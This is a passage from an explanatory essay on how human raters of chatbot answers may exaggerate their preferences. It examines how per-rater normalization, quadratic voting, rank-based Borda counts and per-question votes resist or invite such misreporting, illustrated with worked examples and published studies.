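An exaggerated click therefore has almost no downside for a user, and users are more likely than paid raters to care about the result, since they are the ones who use the chatbot. But they may not know what a click does. A company might use it to adjust one person's account, to train the next model for everyone, or only to keep statistics, and users rarely get the kind of feedback that taught the students in Milan to exaggerate.

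Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also leave users little room to exaggerate. The only milder option is to press neither, so a user exaggerates by pressing thumbs-down on an answer whose only fault is being a bit long.

Cai and Li worry about users who click at random. They propose showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model and checking how often the user picks the stronger one. If p is the share of all people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, a user picks it with probability

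1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where η measures attentiveness and runs from 0 to 1. When p is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70 per cent of the time and a careless one 50 per cent. The method then keeps only the attentive users' choices for training.

This method helps against carelessness but not exaggeration. If the stronger model tends to write more, a user who always votes for long answers will pick it nearly every time, and the method will rate that user as highly attentive. If the weaker model tends to write more, the method will treat the same user as careless and discard their votes.

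### Inconsistent raters

Raters can exaggerate an opinion only if they have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion, and support this with two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms.

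One person scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Another person gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. On its own, each of these scores except the 50 would look like a firm opinion, and the two 100s are the highest scores possible.

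When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's judgement of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but if both halves gave equally many scores, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

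Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency. The scale itself could cause part of the gap, because a person who scores nearly everything above 90 has no room to differ from themselves by 15 points. Severe raters would then look consistent even if they paid no more attention than the others.

Dropping inconsistent raters could also help those who exaggerate. Suppose two of ten raters want a more cautious chatbot and score every request 100, while the other eight give varying scores that average 40. The overall average is 52. The two who always give 100 pass any test of consistency. If the engineers drop the four least consistent raters and the remaining four still average 40, the overall average rises to 60, and the two who exaggerate make up a third of the panel.

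### Why a pile-up of extreme scores proves little

Anyone with access to a dataset like PluriHarms could count the scores at the ends of the scale. A high count would fit the theory of exaggeration, but also several other explanations.

Some raters may hold strong views, and a score of 100 is a reasonable response to a request for help sabotaging a reactor. Others have what psychologists call an extreme response style, a habit of using the ends of the scale whatever the question. Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". The first could honestly give a kind but vague answer 10, and the second could honestly give it 90.

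Where rating is voluntary, the results also depend on who chooses to rate. Suppose the opinions of 1,000 users are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Half of those with an opinion below 1 or above 9 leave a rating, but only one in twenty of the rest do. There are then about 100 extreme ratings and 40 others, so 71 per cent of the ratings come from the most extreme fifth of opinions, even though every rating is honest.

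Moderate ratings would not rule out exaggeration either. A rater who thinks an output deserves a 6 might give it an 8 but go no higher, because they worry about checks that compare their ratings with other raters' ratings.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Strategic raters should change their scores when the rule for combining them changes, while people with strong views or a fixed response style should not. A good experiment would therefore keep the question the same and change only the rule.

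The researchers could ask people how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, from 0 to 100. They would average each participant's answer with either four or 999 answers collected earlier, and set the chatbot to the result. Each participant would then use that chatbot for a while, which gives them a reason to care about the setting. The researchers would tell participants how many earlier answers there are and what their average is. By choosing lenient or strict earlier answers, they could put that average below or above what most participants want without deceiving anyone.

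The table gives the predicted reports of a person whose peak is 60. The middle column is for someone who slightly dislikes misreporting, with the same k of 0.01 as Lena. The last column is for someone who always writes 100, from habit or conviction.

| Announced rule | Exaggeration is free | Slight dislike of misreporting | Always writes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 5 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Mean of 5, others average 55 | 80 | 76 | 100 |
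| Mean of 5, others average 65 | 40 | 44 | 100 |
| Mean of 1,000, others average 55 | 100 | 60.5 | 100 |
| Mean of 1,000, others average 65 | 0 | 59.5 | 100 |

Comparing people's reports when the mean decides with their reports when the median decides, as Puppe and Rollmann did in their vote on €100, shows whether people exaggerate. Changing the announced average of the others' reports shows whether they do it strategically, because a strategic person moves away from that average, whereas a person who likes to fit in moves towards it. Changing the number of reports shows whether people act as if exaggerating had no downside.

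The researchers don't have to know any participant's true peak. If they assign people to rules at random, peaks will be distributed in much the same way under every rule, so a difference in reports must come from the announcement. Everyone would have to answer, because otherwise the difference could come from who chose to take part. Each person should also see only one rule, since Treiman and colleagues found that behaviour from one round of training carries over to the next.

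Participants also have to believe the announcement. In an experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), researchers told some people that a system would update based on their feedback and others that their feedback would only go to researchers for quality control. The system never changed. The first group agreed only mildly that it used their feedback correctly (4.71 on a seven-point scale). Actually using the reports should make the announcement easier to believe, and asking participants at the end could show who believed it.

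The experiment would be affordable. If reports have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people per rule would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point shift in the average report. Testing five rules would take 2,000 participants, about three times as many as Cen and colleagues analysed.

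## Putting every rater on a common scale

A rater who gives mostly 9s and 10s may be enthusiastic, careless with the scale or trying to steer the chatbot. Engineers can limit that rater's influence without knowing the reason. Before combining the ratings, they rescale each person's so that all raters have the same range, spread or total. This per-rater normalization removes the advantage of using bigger numbers than everyone else, but raters can still choose how to distribute their remaining influence.

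### Four ways to rescale

Suppose Nadia scores three answers 6, 7 and 9, and Omar scores the same answers 0, 2 and 6. Omar is harsher and the gaps between his scores are twice as wide, but otherwise the two agree.

| Normalization | What the engineers do | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common range | Subtract the lowest score, divide by the range | 0, 0.33, 1 | 0, 0.33, 1 |
| Standardizing | Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 |
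| Fixed total | Divide by the sum | 0.27, 0.32, 0.41 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| Fixed length | Divide by the root of the sum of squares | 0.47, 0.54, 0.70 | 0, 0.32, 0.95 |

Rescaling Nadia's and Omar's scores to a common range shows that the two agree, and so does standardizing them. Fixing the total or the length does not, because those two methods only divide the scores, and dividing can't correct for one rater being harsher. They suit scores for which zero has a definite meaning, such as graded comparisons, where zero means no preference.

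*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) surveys reasons for normalizing, including fairness, since everyone gets an equal say, and protection against the crudest manipulation, multiplying all one's numbers by a large factor. But a common range does little to stop other kinds of exaggeration. Marta's honest ratings of the library, the pool and the car park were 10, 7 and 0. They already fill the scale, so stretching doesn't change them. It also doesn't change the strategic ballots she might cast, such as 10, 10, 0 or 10, 0, 0.

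### Three issues and three limits

Suppose Nadia's ratings help to settle three separate issues: whether a chatbot cites sources, keeps its answers short and makes jokes. Her stakes, meaning how much she gains for each unit by which an issue moves her way, are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. She has the same influence on each issue, so her gain is proportional to

0.8r₁ + 0.4r₂ + 0.2r₃,

where the r's are her reports. Her best reports depend on what the engineers hold fixed.

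| Limit | Honest reports, scaled to fit | Gain | Best reports | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each report at most 1 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.84 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 |
| Total at most 1 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.6 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 |
| Length at most 1 | 0.87, 0.44, 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.87, 0.44, 0.22 | 0.92 |

With a separate limit on each report, Nadia does best by pushing every report to its limit, which makes all three issues look equally important to her. With a fixed total, any point she puts on jokes would do her four times as much good on sources, so she puts everything on sources and seems not to care about the rest, which is also an exaggeration. With a fixed length, she does best by making her reports proportional to her stakes.

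This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which takes only a few lines to prove here.

1. Let t be Nadia's stakes scaled to length 1, which are 0.87, 0.44 and 0.22.
2. For any reports r of length 1, the squared differences between r and t add up to 1 + 1 − 2(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + r₃t₃).
3. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the expression in brackets is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if r and t are identical.
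4. Nadia's gain is that expression multiplied by the length of her stakes, 0.92. She therefore gains most by reporting t.

Standardizing has the same property, because subtracting the mean and then dividing by the standard deviation fixes the length of a rater's score vector. If a rater has equal influence on every answer they score, and wants the answers they like to score as high as possible, their best standardized scores are the honest ones.

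This requires more than one issue. If the office were deciding only the temperature and scaled every request to the same length, each request would become "warmer" or "colder" with equal strength.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is based on fixing the length, and casting x votes on an issue uses x² credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) traces its development. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proposed that people buy votes with real money, which the organisers then share among the other voters. Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested giving everyone the same number of credits instead, so that rich voters would have no advantage.

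The first vote on an issue costs one credit, the second costs three more and the tenth costs 19 more. Someone who has bought many votes on one issue can therefore get more for their credits on another. With 100 credits, Nadia would ideally buy 8.7 votes on sources, 4.4 on length and 2.2 on jokes. If she can only buy whole votes, the proportions between her votes become less informative, because she does equally well with 9, 4 and 1 votes, with 9, 3 and 3, or with 8, 5 and 3. No other combination within her budget is better.

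Credits and money also have different effects. People who care little about any of the issues buy few votes with money, because they would rather keep it. Georgescu and colleagues argue that results about the money version carry over to credits in a large group, since each person would then spend so little money that any budget would cover it. But leftover credits are worthless in their model, so even a person who hardly cares about any of the issues has a reason to spend them all. We can therefore tell from votes bought with credits which issues matter most to each person, but not which people care most.

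### When influence is unequal

Nadia's best report on each issue is proportional to her stake in it times her influence on it, so her reports match her stakes only if she has equal influence on all three issues. Suppose her influence on jokes is four times as great as on each of the other two issues. The products are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, and her best reports are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67. Jokes look as important to her as sources, although she cares about jokes a quarter as much.

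A vote on a yes-or-no issue has the most influence when the result is likely to be close. Georgescu and colleagues note that Lalley and Weyl, in proving that quadratic pricing leads to the best outcome, assume voters agree on how likely one more vote is to change the result. If voters disagree, those who expect a close result buy more votes than others who care just as much.

In *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, Casella and Gelman (2008) study a simpler system with the same weakness. Each voter has one ordinary vote on each of several proposals and one bonus vote to add wherever they like. If no proposal tends to provoke stronger feelings than the others, everyone adds the bonus vote to the proposal they care about most. But if a proposal attracts many bonus votes, each one is less likely to be decisive. Suppose 70 per cent of voters are expected to use theirs on abortion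 and 10 per cent on parking. By Casella and Gelman's formula, a voter should choose abortion only if they care about it at least 1.54 times as much as about parking.

A limited budget can even give people a reason to abandon their favourite. In the vote on the empty site, Marta could always give the library 10 without limiting her scores for the other plans. Suppose the city switches to quadratic voting, with votes for or against each plan, and only the pool and the car park have a chance of winning. Her best use of 100 credits is about seven votes for the pool and seven against the car park, leaving none for the library. Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting can create this incentive, with or without a fixed budget.

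Training a chatbot for high scores also makes influence unequal across questions, since one vote can matter far more on a closely divided question. A rater who knew which questions were close would put nearly all of their voting weight on them.

A fixed length still protects against some of the worst cases. Nadia's lie about rhyme worked because she reported a strength of 100 when each of the hundred other raters reported 1. If engineers scale every rater to a strength of 1, the rhyming answer totals about 1, against 99.99 for the accurate one. Her other lie still works. She outweighed Omar by claiming to dislike humour as much as she liked detail, and even after scaling, her false report gives the detailed answer 0.53 and the balanced answer 0.5, so the detailed one wins. These two answers differ twice as much in humour as in detail, so what she reports about humour has twice the influence.

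### Surveys with a budget

Most experiments on quadratic voting have used opinion surveys. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) asked Americans about ten policies, including background checks for gun buyers and a ban on abortion. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to an ordinary seven-point scale, from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", and 1,048 to quadratic voting with 100 credits. A third group did both.

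On the ordinary scale, 42 per cent of answers were at one end or the other. With credits, 41 per cent of answers used three or more votes, but these ranged from three to ten, so people who had looked equally committed on the ordinary scale now differed. One person in the third group said they felt very strongly about every policy except sending troops to fight ISIS, but when given credits bought votes on only the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy and equal pay. With credits, the share of people in this group who gave strong answers on at least eight policies fell from 13.1 to 7.2 per cent.

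Some of this moderation comes from the budget, since 100 credits can't buy more than three votes on each of ten policies. But people also seem to have thought harder. They revised about a third of their answers, compared with 8 per cent on the ordinary scale, and took about 30 seconds longer to vote. They liked the survey slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10 instead of 8.5. Fewer people than expected gave a policy zero votes, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some spent leftover credits on policies they had no opinion about.

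*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) tested whether the extra detail means anything. Each of 3,551 Americans answered a survey that used an ordinary scale, the same scale plus a question about how important each issue was to them, or quadratic voting. Respondents could then donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, the researchers invited some of them to write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

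Quadratic votes were better than the ordinary scale at separating people who gave money from people who didn't. The relationship with letter-writing was also at least twice as steep as with the ordinary scale, though this is less certain because fewer people took part. Adding the importance question to the ordinary scale gave a smaller and less consistent improvement. The steepness is partly a result of scoring all three methods from 0 to 1. Quadratic votes cluster near the middle of that range, so the same difference in donations corresponds to a smaller difference in score. The budget also put some people off, with 6 per cent dropping out compared with 1 per cent in the other groups.

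None of these answers decided a policy, so respondents had no strategic reason to exaggerate on either form, but many still used the ends of the ordinary scale. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that some were repeating their party's position on issues they cared little about. The surveys therefore show that a budget makes people set priorities, but not that strategic voters would report those priorities honestly.

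An experiment on the US federal budget compared all three kinds of limit. In *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017) recruited more than 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a current budget and moved it towards what they wanted. The researchers averaged every ten changes and passed the result to the next workers. The researchers limited the change to each item, the sum of the changes, or the sum of their squares.

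Each worker in this experiment wanted a particular amount spent on each item, such as defence or health care. Their stake in an item is therefore how much a small change in it would help them, which depends on the current budget. If the limit is on the sum of the squared changes, a worker's best small change to each item is proportional to their stake in it. If each item has its own limit, workers should change every item by the full amount allowed, and the budget should settle at the median of what people want for each item.

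Only the separate limits produced a consistent result. All six runs, by three groups of workers from different starting points, arrived at the same budget. Except on health care, that budget closely matched the median of what other workers said they wanted. With a limit on the sum of squares, the groups settled on two different budgets. With a limit on the sum of changes, even runs by the same workers sometimes ended at different budgets. Garg and colleagues think these outcomes were stable and more votes would not have brought them together. So the limit with the best incentives in the three-issue example may give less repeatable results in practice.

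### Relative utilitarianism

Economists have also studied normalization as a principle for deciding what is best for a group. Under relative utilitarianism, each person's least preferred option counts as 0 and their favourite as 1, and the option with the highest sum is best. The numbers in between come from choices among lotteries. Marta's 7 out of 10 for the pool means she would be equally happy with getting the pool for certain or with a 70 per cent chance of the library and a 30 per cent chance of the car park.

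In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that this is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) give a simpler derivation. Their main condition is that the trade-off between two people's interests depends only on those two people's preferences. They also require that redundant options do not affect these trade-offs and that the rule treats everyone alike.

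The rule fails one of Arrow's original conditions, because adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose a city is choosing between the pool and the library, and 60 per cent prefer the pool. Each person's favourite counts as 1 and the other plan as 0, so the pool wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Then someone proposes the car park, which the pool's supporters hate. The car park now gets their 0 and the library moves up to nearly 1, which can put the library ahead.

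| | Pool | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent of voters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 40 per cent of voters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.2 |

The library now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about it or the pool. Dhillon and Mertens argue that this is unavoidable if comparisons between people rest on preferences alone. We can then judge how strongly someone prefers the pool to the library only by how they compare both with something else.

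The pool's supporters can also undo the change by rating the library 0, which puts the pool back ahead by 0.6 to 0.4. With a list of separate options, relative utilitarianism is a rating vote in which software stretches each ballot to fill the scale. Nuñez and Laslier's result therefore applies, and strategic voters in a large election need only the highest and lowest ratings.

*Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 2001) considers a different problem, in which people divide goods among themselves and can lie about how much they value them. It shows that the division a market would produce if everyone had the same income is an equilibrium outcome, and gives conditions under which every equilibrium outcome is of this kind. Lying in this setting need not lead to an absurd or lopsided result. But people's reports may be false, and the outcome generally isn't the one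 with the highest sum of their real, rescaled satisfaction.

### Raters who score only some answers

So far every rater has scored the same items. In a large dataset, each rater sees only a small share of the answers, so normalizing each rater's scores separately can make things worse. Suppose Nadia and Omar agree perfectly about five answers, but each scores a different subset of them.

| Answer | Nadia's score | Omar's score | Nadia, stretched | Omar, stretched | Omar, rescaled to match Nadia |
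|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| X | 3 | – | 1 | – | – |
| Y | – | 4 | – | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Z | – | 10 | – | 1 | 4.5 |

After stretching, answer X gets 1 and answer Y only 0.33, though both raters would agree that Y is better. X is at the top of Nadia's scale only because she never saw a really good answer. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that no reasonable method that normalizes each person separately can avoid this problem in general.

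They propose an algorithm called Mehestan, after an early parliament in Asia, which uses the answers that raters have in common.

1. It stretches each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of raters, it compares their gaps on answers that both scored. Nadia's gap between V and W is 0.5 and Omar's is 0.11, so his scores need multiplying by 4.5 to match hers. With many raters, it averages these factors over everyone a rater can be compared with.
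3. It compares the levels of the rescaled scores in the same way and shifts harsh or generous raters up or down. Nadia and Omar need no shift, since both have V at 0.
4. It combines the adjusted scores for each answer, using a form of the median that limits any one person's effect.

The last column of the table shows Omar's scores after he has been matched to Nadia. The order and the relative sizes of the gaps are now correct.

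Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers the true scores, up to a choice of units, under three conditions. Raters must differ only in how they use the scale, any two raters must have both scored some pair of answers and each given those two answers different scores, and enough people must score each answer. If true quality has five evenly spaced levels and no rater may move any score by more than 0.1, the proof requires more than 1,280 raters per answer.

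A test of Mehestan used simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. Every honest voter had the same underlying opinions but reported them on a randomly stretched and shifted scale. Half of the voters skipped the best fifth of the items and the other half skipped the worst fifth. Mehestan recovered the true scores when voters rated enough items, but stretching each voter's scores separately and taking medians did not. When voters rated very few items, Mehestan did worse than this simpler method because too few voters had rated the same items.

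In another test, the researchers added malicious voters who all gave the same random scores to every item. A version of Mehestan with no limit on each person's effect did badly, because the false scores also distorted the scales of honest voters. The version with the limit of 0.1 did better. But these attackers were not trying to raise a particular item, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a strategic voter could gain by misreporting.

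The scaling step does let such a voter exaggerate. Suppose Omar wants Z to do well and scores W at 1.1 instead of 2. His stretched gap between V and W falls to 0.011, so matching him to Nadia now means multiplying by 45, and his scaled score for Z rises from 4.5 to 45. The limits in Mehestan would reduce the effect on the result. Still, he has greatly exaggerated his opinion of Z without changing the score he gave it, by understating the difference between two answers he doesn't care about.

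### What a common scale costs

Normalization gives people with weak preferences as much say as people with strong ones. In the college-advice example, the low-income minority's 8-point preference for mentioning the Pell Grant outweighed the well-off majority's 1-point preference for leaving it out, until everyone exaggerated. Stretching honest scores for these two answers to a common range has the same effect as the exaggeration, because it turns each person's two scores into a 1 and a 0.

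With more questions, the result depends on what else people care about. Say there is one other question, and the gap between its two answers is 8 points for the well-off raters and 2 for the low-income raters. If engineers fix each rater's length, the well-off raters' preference about the grant becomes 0.12 and the low-income raters' becomes 0.97, so the chatbot mentions the grant. If the well-off raters' gap on the other question is only 1, their preference about the grant becomes 0.71 and the chatbot leaves it out. They care no more about the grant than before, but they have more influence over it because they care less about the other question.

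Raters who choose what to score can also get around normalization. Suppose Nadia would score two history answers 5 and 6, and two other answers 0 and 10. After her scores are stretched to run from 0 to 1, the gap between the history answers is 0.1. If she skips the other two answers, the gap becomes 1. Mehestan would largely correct this if many other raters had scored the history answers, but normalizing each rater separately can't.

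A rater can also raise some answers' scores by adding a throwaway rating. Nadia's scores of 6, 7 and 9 become 0, 0.33 and 1 when stretched. If she also gives a 0 to some nonsense that has no chance of winning, they become 0.67, 0.78 and 1. With standardizing, the extra 0 raises the answer she scored 6 from −1.07 to 0.15. Engineers can prevent both tricks by requiring everyone to score every answer in the same set, but this is impractical for a large dataset and impossible when users rate their own conversations.

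Fixing the length creates a further problem, which Georgescu and colleagues consider the most worrying feature of quadratic voting. People can get more votes from the same credits by agreeing to buy them together. If Nadia cares only about sources and Omar only about jokes, each can buy ten votes on their own issue with 100 credits. If they agree to buy about seven votes each on both issues, each issue gets 14. A hundred people who each care about a different issue could raise the votes on every issue from ten to a hundred. Nobody reading their ballots would see any exaggeration, because each ballot would show one vote on every issue.

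## Keeping only the order or the direction of each judgement

Even after rescaling, raters choose the distances between their scores. Omar made answer Z look ten times better by changing a score he didn't care about. Engineers can discard these distances and keep only each person's ranking of the answers, or their preferred answer when there are two. Raters then have no way to report how much better one answer is than another, whether honestly or with exaggeration.

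### Averaging ranks

A rank transform replaces each person's scores with points based on rank. With three options, the last gets 0 points, the middle one 1 and the favourite 2. Nadia's scores of 6, 7 and 9 become 0, 1 and 2, and so do Omar's scores of 0, 2 and 6. Adding up or averaging these points gives the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. The first row of the table shows the result when everyone reports honestly, and the other rows show what happens when people misreport.

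| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Two of blue's supporters put red last | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| All three put red last | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| All three put red last, and red's supporters put green first | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Blue's supporters can't exaggerate their support for blue, because each can give it at most 2 points. But each can take a point from red by ranking it last, which voting theorists call burying a rival. If two of them do this, blue wins.

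On a rating form, a blue supporter could give red and green the same low score. A ranking doesn't allow this, so a blue supporter who moves red down must move green up, even though they like green least. This makes burying red risky. If all three blue supporters do it, red's supporters can get green elected by ranking it first, and they prefer green to blue. Green then wins although it is nobody's favourite and three of the five voters like it least.

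Burying a rival takes more points from it when the list is longer. With ten options, moving a rival from second place to last takes away eight points. Adding an option can also change the result, even when everyone ranks honestly. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count is sensitive to near-copies, which are common among chatbot answers because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Suppose someone adds navy to the list of colours, and everyone honestly ranks it just below blue. Blue now beats red by 11 points to 9.

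### Why a pooled fit behaves like a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that scores fitted to raters' pooled choices follow the Borda count, even though raters seldom rank a whole list of answers. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof.

1. Take any answer and look at how often raters choose it over a randomly drawn alternative. This average win rate is its Borda count on another scale. Red's 7 points, for instance, are 7 wins in 10 comparisons, since five people each compare it with two rivals.
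2. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals the actual one. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit.
3. The predicted win rate depends on an answer's score in the same way for every answer, and it rises with the score. So the answer with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score.

When the model is fitted to the honest choices among colours, it gives red a score of 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24. It predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose red over blue, but 60 per cent chose blue.

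The proof assumes that engineers know how all raters would split on every pair and that each answer can have any score. The result can also change if engineers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, as many developers do, according to Halpern and colleagues. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, and blue wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another exception from Xiao and colleagues, in which a single person judges each comparison and the fit respects majority preferences.

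Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters may gain by misreporting, because voters can gain by misreporting under the Borda count. For example, a rater who wants blue to win and prefers red to green can still choose green over red. This is compatible with the finding by Wojtowicz and colleagues that raters can't do better than always picking the answer they prefer, because that finding applies to a chatbot that faces the same pairs in use as in training and picks each answer with the predicted probability. The false vote makes such a chatbot give green more often when the choice is between red and green. If the chatbot instead always gives the best-scoring of the three answers, the rater loses nothing by the false vote, because the chatbot never has to choose between red and green alone.

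Ranks also lose information when everyone is honest. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, raters value three answers as follows.

| Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average Borda points | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A has by far the highest average value and beats each rival by 60 to 40, yet B wins the Borda count. The largest group prefers A to B by 7 points, which counts as one step in the ranking. The second group prefers B to A by only 3 points, but this counts as two steps because C lies in between. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that playing down extreme values can be bad, but can also be good, since giving most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the Borda count ranks answers by average value if raters' departures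 from that average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer.

Counting ranks differently would not make everyone honest. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when three or more options can win, any voting rule that doesn't involve chance sometimes rewards misreporting, unless one voter alone decides the result. Their theorem does not cover choices between two options.

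### Voting on one question at a time

Suppose a chatbot faces many questions, each with two possible answers. Its engineers hold a separate vote on each question and record only which answer each person prefers. They can decide by majority, require two-thirds support for risky answers, or use an average, where the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to its votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely and the chatbot always follows a unanimous vote.

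For each question, let q be how often it comes up and s be Nadia's stake, meaning how much more she values answer A than answer B. The stake is negative if she prefers B. Let f be the result of the vote, from −1 if the chatbot always gives B to 1 if it always gives A. Compared with a chatbot that tosses a coin, her satisfaction is

½(q₁f₁s₁ + q₂f₂s₂ + …).

1. Nadia's vote on a question affects only that question's f, so it changes only one term in the sum.
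2. If she prefers A, s is positive and the term rises with f. A vote for A can't lower f, so it is her best vote, whatever the others do.
3. If she prefers B, s is negative and a vote for B is best for the same reason.
4. Honest votes make every term as large as she can make it. No combination of false votes can give her a larger sum.

The size of her stake matters to Nadia but not to how she should vote, and claiming a larger one would have no effect.

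The proof needs the questions to be separable. One part of this is that Nadia's satisfaction with one question must not depend on the result of another. Suppose people vote on whether answers should cite sources and whether they should be long, and Nadia values the combinations like this:

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| With sources | 10 | 0 |
| Without sources | 4 | 6 |

Her favourite is a long answer with sources. But if she expects the others to vote for short answers, she should vote against sources, because she finds a short answer full of references useless. Her best vote on sources therefore depends on how the others vote on length.

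A vote on one question must also not affect the results of the others. Choosing a colour doesn't meet this condition, because a vote between red and green helps decide whether blue wins. Splitting a decision into pairs therefore doesn't make it separable if the chatbot must still give a single answer.

A reward model with few features may be unable to settle each question as people voted. But Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if satisfaction is a weighted sum of the model's features, some setting of the model gives every person the same total satisfaction as the separate votes would, or comes as close to it as the engineers want.

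Fitting a separate model to each rater can also amount to a vote on directions. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the raters' weights on each feature. If engineers can set each feature independently, the chatbot's behaviour depends essentially on whether each median is positive or negative.

### The price of ignoring intensity

Suppose 100 people vote on whether a chatbot's recipes should carry an allergy warning. Ninety-nine find the warning slightly annoying and would each lose 1 point of satisfaction. Omar has a severe nut allergy and would gain 1,000. Compared with a coin toss, always giving the warning would raise total satisfaction by 450.5 points. If the chatbot instead follows the average of the votes, it gives the warning 1 per cent of the time, which lowers the total by 441.5 points.

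If Omar's gain were only 10 points, the ballots would be identical, but the best policy would be never to give the warning. No rule that uses only the directions can be right in both cases. The potential loss is also unlimited, because Omar's stake could be a million points without changing a single vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that when votes are averaged with any fixed weights, some set of preferences makes the result worth an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total, provided that more than one person's satisfaction counts.

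They also show that, under averaged votes, the loss per person is at most the average size of the difference between two answers, multiplied by the average distance between a person's preferences and the group's average preferences. A chatbot tailored to one person serves that person's preferences at least as well as the best compromise does, so it can serve the group's average preferences worse than the compromise does only to the extent that the person's preferences differ from that average. In the allergy example, this limit is 19.8 points per person and the actual loss is 8.9.

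Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how large the loss is in practice, using people's choices in four settings. One was Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements about chatbot answers, from which they took 2,387 raters. The others covered which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, and whom a driverless car should spare in the online experiment Moral Machine. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, then compared averaged votes with the policy that gives the highest total satisfaction.

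| Setting | Average split of votes | Satisfaction lost | Loss if stakes and splits were all equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 83–17 | 15.7% | 34% |
| Chatbot answers | 80–20 | 26.0% | 40% |
| Donated food | 76–24 | 31.0% | 48% |
| Moral Machine | 71–29 | 41.8% | 59% |

The losses are far smaller than in the worst case because, as Wojtowicz and colleagues explain, these datasets don't have a passionate minority opposing an almost indifferent majority. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. On chatbot answers and in Moral Machine, people often also disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. The size of the majorities predicts the loss better than the type of disagreement does, since the loss was larger for food than for chatbot answers.

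Ignoring intensity can't explain all of the loss. If everyone had the same stake and every vote split 80 to 20, the best policy would always follow the majority. Averaging would follow the minority a fifth of the time, which alone would lose 40 per cent, as the last column shows. The actual losses are smaller because majorities tended to be larger on questions where more was at stake. A majority vote on each question would avoid the loss from averaging, but the researchers didn't test one. When choices were nearly deterministic, averaging also had an advantage that the totals don't show, because satisfaction varied less from person to person than under the policy with the highest total.

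The data could also understate the loss, because the researchers inferred how much people cared from how consistently they chose, and consistency can be a poor measure of that. The test is good evidence that averaged votes work tolerably when stakes are ordinary, but it could easily miss a rare, very large stake.

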